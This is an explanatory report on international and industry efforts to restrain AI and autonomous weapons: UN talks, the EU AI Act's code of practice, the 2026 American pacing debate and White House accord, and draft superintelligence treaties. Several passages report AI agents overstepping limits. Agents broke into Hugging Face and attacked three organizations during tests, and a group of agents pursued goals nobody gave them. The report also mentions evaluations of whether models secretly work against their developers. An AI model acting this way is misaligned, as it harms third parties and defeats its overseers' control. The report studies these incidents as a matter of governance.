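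Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons has grown but has not produced a treaty. In 2018, 26 of the 88 states at the talks opposed the weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel declined to back those 26, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. By the 2021 Review Conference, 68 states were calling for a legal instrument, and Russia, India and the United States were among the opponents of a new treaty, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text.

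Before the next Review Conference, in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on one, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 states wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

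After negotiating through the last night, the members gave the experts two more years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reported that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This mandate goes further than the one from 2021, which set no concrete goal. But in 2028 any member will again be able to block a binding text.

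The convention's protocols bind only the states that accept them, so Russia and the United States could have let other states write a protocol and declined to join it. They opposed binding rules anyway, probably because they expected a treaty to put pressure on them even if they didn't join, as the 1963 treaty did on France.

### Going round the veto

One alternative is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and adopt a text, so no single state can veto it. The Assembly adopted the test ban after India had blocked it in Geneva. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. But the Assembly cannot make any state ratify a treaty, so states can still refuse to join.

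Another alternative is a treaty among willing states. In 1996, members of the same weapons convention agreed on limits for landmines that many governments thought too weak. Canada then invited states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one separately. They signed it in 1997, and it took effect in March 1999, after 40 ratifications. More than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never have. After the 2021 talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners wanted to repeat this approach. Willing states would agree first and then press the others, which had largely worked for mines, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

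That judgment now looks too optimistic. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Russia is not a member and was using mines in Ukraine, and the five countries no longer felt safe without mines of their own.

Their departure supports the best argument for a veto, that a ban without the states that matter may bind only harmless ones. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that diplomats made this point, saying a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries adopting it made no autonomous weapons. It could even do harm if members gave up a means of defence that their enemies kept. A consensus rule at least ensures that any agreement is acceptable to the producers. It can also still allow a ban, as in 1995, when the same convention produced a protocol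 against blinding lasers, which the big military powers were evidently willing to give up.

The strength of this defence depends on how much the members' restraint is worth while others carry on. Mines mostly injure people where armies lay them, so a country at peace that gives them up protects its own civilians whatever its neighbors do. The calculation changes if it fears invasion. Giving up autonomous weapons may be worth less if they give an army a decisive advantage. If one outsider can cancel the whole benefit, as in the harsher version of the five-developer example, the others are better off with a rule that stops the agreement from taking effect until that outsider joins.

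The five recognized nuclear powers did not resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, or after North Korea's tests. They evidently still found restraint worthwhile with three nuclear-armed states outside the test ban, so the treaty need not have required those states to ratify it.

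## The European code of practice for AI: refusing a voluntary code backed by law

No AI developer could veto the AI Act, which the EU adopted as ordinary legislation in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks.

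The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company can refuse to sign the code and prove its compliance another way, but the Act still binds it.

### The law and the code

Under the Act, a provider is a company that puts a model on the market under its own name. All providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

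Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), 100 times the amount at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

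The Act leaves most of the detail to the code. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for assessing and limiting dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. It goes ahead with a model only if the risk stays within a limit that the company itself has set in advance. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a pause.

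The chapter also covers how companies divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Companies must give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

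### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small companies that probably have no model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter affects far fewer than 21 companies.

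On 18 July 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Neither the first list of signatories nor the September 2026 list included any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

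Meta's stated reasons are those of an objector, but a free rider could have given the same ones. Its later behavior doesn't settle which it is. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that in July 2026 Meta signed a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Meta therefore does not reject European codes on principle, but a company that only wanted to avoid compliance costs would also sign the codes that cost little to follow and refuse the expensive ones.

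### What refusal costs

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how it intends to treat the two groups.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | The same |
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Uses other adequate means and explains why they are adequate |
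| Routine scrutiny | Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code | May get more requests for information and for access to test its models |
| First year, to August 2026 | Commission assumes good faith if it has not yet carried out every commitment | No such promise |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Reduction in fines | Possible for commitments it has carried out | None on this ground |

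A company that opts out of one chapter loses these advantages only for that chapter. xAI therefore has to prove in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

When the European Commission released the code, it described the main benefits of signing as less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signing does not guarantee that a company is complying. Under the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised standards, the technical standards meant to replace the code, will give a presumption of compliance, though UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) says that signing does too.

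The possible reduction in fines is probably worth little to a large company. Suppose a developer has worldwide annual sales of €50 billion and so faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If it sees a 10% chance of that fine and expects signing to cut the fine by a fifth, signing saves it €30 million on average, less than a thousandth of its annual sales. If the code would delay a major product by even a week, the developer might reasonably prefer to prove compliance another way.

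The Commission can approve a code through an implementing act, a form of EU secondary legislation, which gives the code "general validity" throughout the EU. That might prevent companies from refusing the code as Meta did.

### Does the code go beyond the law?

The official answer to Kaplan's objection, quoted by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, is that the code helps companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". A company that thinks a measure in the code goes too far can refuse to sign and meet those duties in some other way.

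This reply is formally correct, but the code influences what the Commission expects of companies that refuse it. Under the guidelines, these companies can show compliance with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the code's. A company that does less than the code asks may then have to justify each difference. The Act also doesn't list the four risk-management jobs. In its 2026 report on them, the Commission interprets the code by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret a statute.

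Critics of the code are therefore right that it has some force even for those who reject it. But the Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate" risks, and somebody has to decide what is enough. Without a code, officials would have to decide separately for each company, and Meta would probably face more legal uncertainty than it does now. The guidelines are not binding either, and a company that disagrees with the Commission's reading of the Act can ask the EU's courts to overrule it.

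### The first year of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order safety measures, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Borak, they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that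 ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide sales.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, the safety questions covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, the access companies give outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

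Refusing to sign the code does not seem to have determined which companies received requests. The safety requests went to companies with the most advanced models. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the whole code, as well as Chinese companies, which had not signed any of it. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. The guidelines warn that non-signatories may face more requests over the life of a model, but there is little sign of this in the first round.

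The next companies to face formal action may well be signatories. In December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing the replies. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organizations during tests.

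Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If proceedings follow, other developers may conclude that disclosing an incident exposes them to enforcement. Every provider of a model with systemic risk has to report serious incidents, whether or not it has signed the code, but the Commission may never learn of an incident that a company doesn't report.

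An open letter from three civil society groups, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), makes a similar point about the rules as a whole. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, the code rewards companies that write good documents, which may not be the ones with the safest models.

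### How far the European market reaches

The European code has a law behind it, unlike the voluntary accord that American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. That law gets its force from access to a large market. The usual argument is that every major developer will comply because none can afford to give up its European customers.

The argument holds only up to a point, which depends on how much each company earns in Europe. Suppose the developer with sales of €50 billion makes €10 billion of those sales in the EU and earns a profit of €3 billion on them. Losing that profit is a stronger threat than a single fine of €1.5 billion. But if holding back a dangerous model would cost the company €5 billion, it would do better to leave Europe. A developer that gives its models away for download and sells almost nothing in Europe has little to lose. The Commission could order it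 to withdraw a model, but nobody can recall the copies users already have.

Companies have shown that they will delay releases in Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That December its chief lobbyist, Nick Clegg, told Virkkunen that "regulatory delays" meant Europeans were getting AI much later than others, according to an email obtained by The Irish Times and reported in *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026). Clegg had an interest in saying so, and both statements predate the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. They are evidence that Meta could tolerate a delay in Europe, but not that the Act has driven any company out.

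A developer's departure from Europe is worse for safety than the withdrawal of most other products. Keeping a dangerous toy out of European shops protects European children from it, but a dangerous AI model withheld from Europe can still help someone elsewhere attack a European hospital.

The Act also only partly covers models that developers don't sell. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a service offered to others depends on it. But a company could train a model in California or Hangzhou, use it there only for AI research, and probably have no obligations under the Act. This gap is serious because the summer's attacks happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could treat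 the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. That argument is probably stronger against companies that sell their models in Europe than against those that don't.

The EU also depends on technology that others control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for all users, according to TASR's *Virkkunenová*. The government later lifted the restrictions, but the EU began negotiating for permanent access to the best American models, as Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială devine o armă geopolitică* reported. The EU will find it awkward to ban one of these models while it is asking for access to them.

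Enforcement could also provoke American retaliation. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. President Trump has threatened tariffs in response to European penalties on American technology companies, and The Irish Times reports that the Commission now weighs such fines carefully. Because tariffs would hurt the EU too, its threat to fine an American developer is less credible by Yu's test than its threat to fine a European one, though the same law applies to both.

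## American AI companies in 2026: a voluntary accord and blocked bills

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act, so an American developer that refuses to slow down breaks no federal rule on AI. The leading companies have made most of their safety promises in policies that they wrote and can change. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now take into account what rivals do.

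### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger.

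Rivals can stop OpenAI's clause from applying by using good safeguards, whereas Anthropic's depends on how close rivals are to Anthropic. Because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will probably seldom have the lead that would commit it to pausing.

Either way, one company's restraint depends on the rival least willing to hold back. Suppose each of the five developers has a 10% chance of carrying on regardless, and the willing ones hold back only if everyone does. All five then hold back 59% of the time, and otherwise none does. If the willing ones held back unconditionally, 4.5 of the five would do so on average. If each developer's restraint helps regardless of what the others do, unconditional promises produce an expected total gain of 22.5, compared with 14.8 for conditional ones. But if a single outsider cancels the benefit of everyone else's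 restraint, conditional promises still produce 14.8 and unconditional ones only 7, because the willing developers often slow down without any benefit. Whether Anthropic was right to drop its pledge therefore depends partly on which of these cases better describes the danger from AI.

Like a contingent offer, a conditional promise can discourage free riding if rivals believe it. But a company has to promise to hold back when the others do. A policy that lists only the company's grounds for carrying on gives rivals little reason to stop.

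Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November. Six weeks is less than the usual gap between American developers, so we can't infer from these pauses what either company would do if holding back risked its place at the frontier.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had pursued goals that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this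 forecast.

In the first of Amodei's three steps, the one Anthropic committed to unilaterally, outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access check whether each frontier company follows its own safety practices. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would need government support because it is "legally challenging".

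In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He deals with China mainly by excluding it. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protecting American models from theft and copying. He also describes four possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan list from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, pre-release testing of models, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown or pause.

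Exclusion matters to the plan because of timing. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two". But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones carried on as before, they would lose six months of their lead. So the United States can gain a year or two only if its lead grows or China slows down too. China might slow down somewhat without any agreement, to the extent that its developers learn from American models.

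The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes the essay for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. A change in how much the laggard fears a catastrophe ends this scenario, and cutting its chip supply does not produce that change. According to the article, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The criticism seems fair with respect to persuasion, although a laggard without enough chips may be unable to sprint, whatever it believes.

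### Endorsements and refusals

Three of Amodei's main competitors backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

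They meant different things. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not prevent accidents inside a company, such as the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test of an unreleased model. Altman accepted that progress should be slower than it could be, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to act.

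Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Either an objector or a free rider could take this position, as with Meta's refusal of the European code.

President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said "whoever wins AI wins". In the five-developer example, that belief makes the gain from defecting much larger, because a head start could decide everything. In China, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

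David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This is a reasonable test of the companies' sincerity, but a sincere company would also fail it if it expected slowing down alone to achieve nothing.

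### The White House accord

Two weeks later Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes four commitments, which cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment and a board committee that receives the reports. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, CNA reported.

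| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to oversee the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessment | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

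The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It contains no penalty for missing a deadline or leaving. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might be sued for deceiving its customers or investors, but it could avoid that risk by promising less.

Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch where the six signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the European code, did not sign the accord, and neither did any foreign developer. These companies may never have been asked to sign, so their absence does not show that they refused.

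The accord attracted even Zuckerberg, probably because it requires so little. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to his position than to Amodei's, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety finds that the commitments go little further than frontier companies' earlier promises. Barrett's work on environmental treaties would predict that an agreement like this one, with no enforcement mechanism, can include nearly everyone if it changes little.

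AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* quotes several critics, including Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. It could help such a law pass, because companies that already employ auditors would have less to lose from a law requiring them.

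### What became of employee-like access

In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the agreements' terms with the pledge.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material from the two public reports |
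| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second study |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

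The evaluators can access unreleased models, and some can also access training data and monitoring records. OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavorable. No law required OpenAI to make these concessions.

But the access is temporary and limited to agreed topics. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk only to some employees. None of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Amodei put first. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They know the company well, but being fired gives them a reason to be critical.

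OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says common standards for this kind of evaluation do not exist yet. It also presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, since the accord only commits companies to an independent assessment. A weak agreement can therefore make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise, because the company can truthfully say it does what all the signatories agreed to.

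Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in November. It will pay one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That gives Accenture a large financial incentive not to publish bad news about Anthropic. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and charging the companies for them.

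### Why rivals can't just agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds, including price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of the justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. The law firm expects courts to look more favorably on companies that invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

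Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. A law on joint research gives companies some protection, but it is poorly suited to an agreement not to do research.

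Dealing with a holdout could be riskier still. Suppose four of the five developers agreed to deny the fifth access to their data centers until it slowed down. That would be a boycott, and the Supreme Court has condemned boycotts even by people with a sympathetic cause. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients had jointly refused new cases until the city of Washington raised their fees, and the Court held this illegal without weighing its benefits. Paying the fifth developer to slow down would be no safer, because antitrust law exists to prevent companies from paying competitors to compete less. Without the government's help, private companies therefore can't safely exclude a rival or pay it to slow down, and they have no power to compel it, so they can only hold back separately and leave the rival free to refuse.

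Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The leaders of all four companies publicly supported pacing in September. Meta's chief executive did not, and Meta is not a defendant, so companies that supported an agreement faced a legal risk that Meta avoided by refusing. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can express the same opinion on the same day without making one.

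Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety and pacing. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry the waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

The accord may provide a partial substitute. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this promise could be the accord's most important part if it works like an antitrust waiver. The administration could decline to sue companies for meetings that it encouraged. But full protection would require an act of Congress, because the accord has no legal force and can't stop customers or competitors from suing. Those who win can usually collect three times their losses.

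### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American labs already had a similar complaint in August, when the government kept the rules of a voluntary review scheme private.

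Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company volunteers for a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors that find it harder to bear. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that many potential evaluators have personal or financial ties to Anthropic. The American Conservative points out, for example, that METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

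Another Il Foglio article, *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), gives part of the reply. It argues that a company that lets evaluators in on its own gives credible evidence that it is serious, because it has to spend money and give up secrecy to do so. The article does not count the other two steps, which also bind competitors, as evidence of this kind. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

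The charge is stronger against some rules than others. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $100 million. Rules that require audits should therefore exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier, so that the cost falls mostly on companies that can afford it.

Limits on progress work differently. A ceiling on capability holds back only the companies that have reached it and lets the rest catch up, so it hurts the leaders most. A limit on the rate of progress that applies to everyone keeps the leaders in front for as long as it lasts. India complained that a nuclear test ban would do the same for the established nuclear powers. Amodei proposes limiting the rate of progress. His proposal might still be good for safety, but a company that is behind has a legitimate reason to refuse it unless it gets an exemption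 or some other compensation.

### What one senator can block

Congress could bind every American developer with an ordinary law, but two attempts to move quickly on AI bills failed in September. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the first on 16 September, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected to the second on 29 September, the day of the accord.

Their objections blocked the bills because supporters had asked to pass them by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate skip its usual steps and pass a bill at once if no senator present objects. It is meant for matters that nobody opposes, and objecting has almost no downside for the objector.

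After an objection, the Senate's majority leader can still bring up the bill in the normal way, which may require two rounds of votes to end debate, first on whether to consider the bill and then on the bill itself. Each round needs 60 of the 100 senators and can be followed by up to 30 hours of further debate. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. A single opponent can therefore make the Senate spend about a week on a bill, which is a long time when it has many other things to do, but it takes 41 senators to stop the bill altogether. Cruz has more influence than most senators because he chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on AI.

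The House of Representatives must also pass the bill, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. Given what Trump said in September, his veto was probably a bigger obstacle than either senator. The accord suggests that he might accept a law requiring audits, but it gives no sign that he would accept a limit on the pace of development.

A Quinnipiac University poll cited by Eastland found that more than seven in ten voters prefer candidates who favor stricter rules on AI. But supporters of legislation want very different laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and at the end of November he published what he called an early outline of possible legislation.

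According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's outline would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. The European law only partly covers these stages. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as release. The outline would also require embedded evaluators and limit how much of AI development companies could hand over to AI. A holdout could not escape these rules by using its model only internally, but it could still move its work to another country.

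In early December the administration was still setting dates for the voluntary accord. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term on 3 January 2027, and supporters must then reintroduce them. That deadline gave the September objections more force than the Senate's rules alone did, because a bill that loses the fast route so late in a term may run out of time on the slow one.

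## A superintelligence ban led by the United States and China

An American law can restrain every developer in the United States but none in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper's draft agreement therefore restricts even states that never sign it.

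The authors work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The authors concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

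A single outsider could undo everyone else's restraint, as in the harsher version of the five-developer example, so any developer able to build superintelligence holds a veto. The draft is meant to remove these vetoes by keeping outsiders from getting the means to build superintelligence.

Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. People could keep using existing models.

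### Two states with vetoes

The draft refers to its own entry into force but does not say how many states must join first. The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. Both must approve the budget, any amendment and any challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at a day's notice. Other member states can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them, so a state that dislikes a change can only withdraw.

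Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government could stop a medium-sized project in France or India. The technical body that runs the agreement from day to day must pass everything it learns to both governments, and either can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI and because they want rule changes to require agreement from only a few parties. The Council could later admit other powerful states.

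These vetoes weaken enforcement against the two states that matter most. Either can block a challenge inspection of its own sites, which leaves the other to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. Either can also block tighter limits. The head of the technical body can tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a veto kept the limit unchanged for two years, developers could stay within it while training models that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start.

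*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty draft shares much of its text with the governance team's draft, including the rules on outsiders and withdrawal, but distributes power quite differently.

| | Governance team's draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
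| Challenge inspections | Both must agree | Majority of the council |
| Training limits | Both must agree to lasting changes | Majority of the council |
| Amendments | Both must agree; other members have no vote | Any member can block them |
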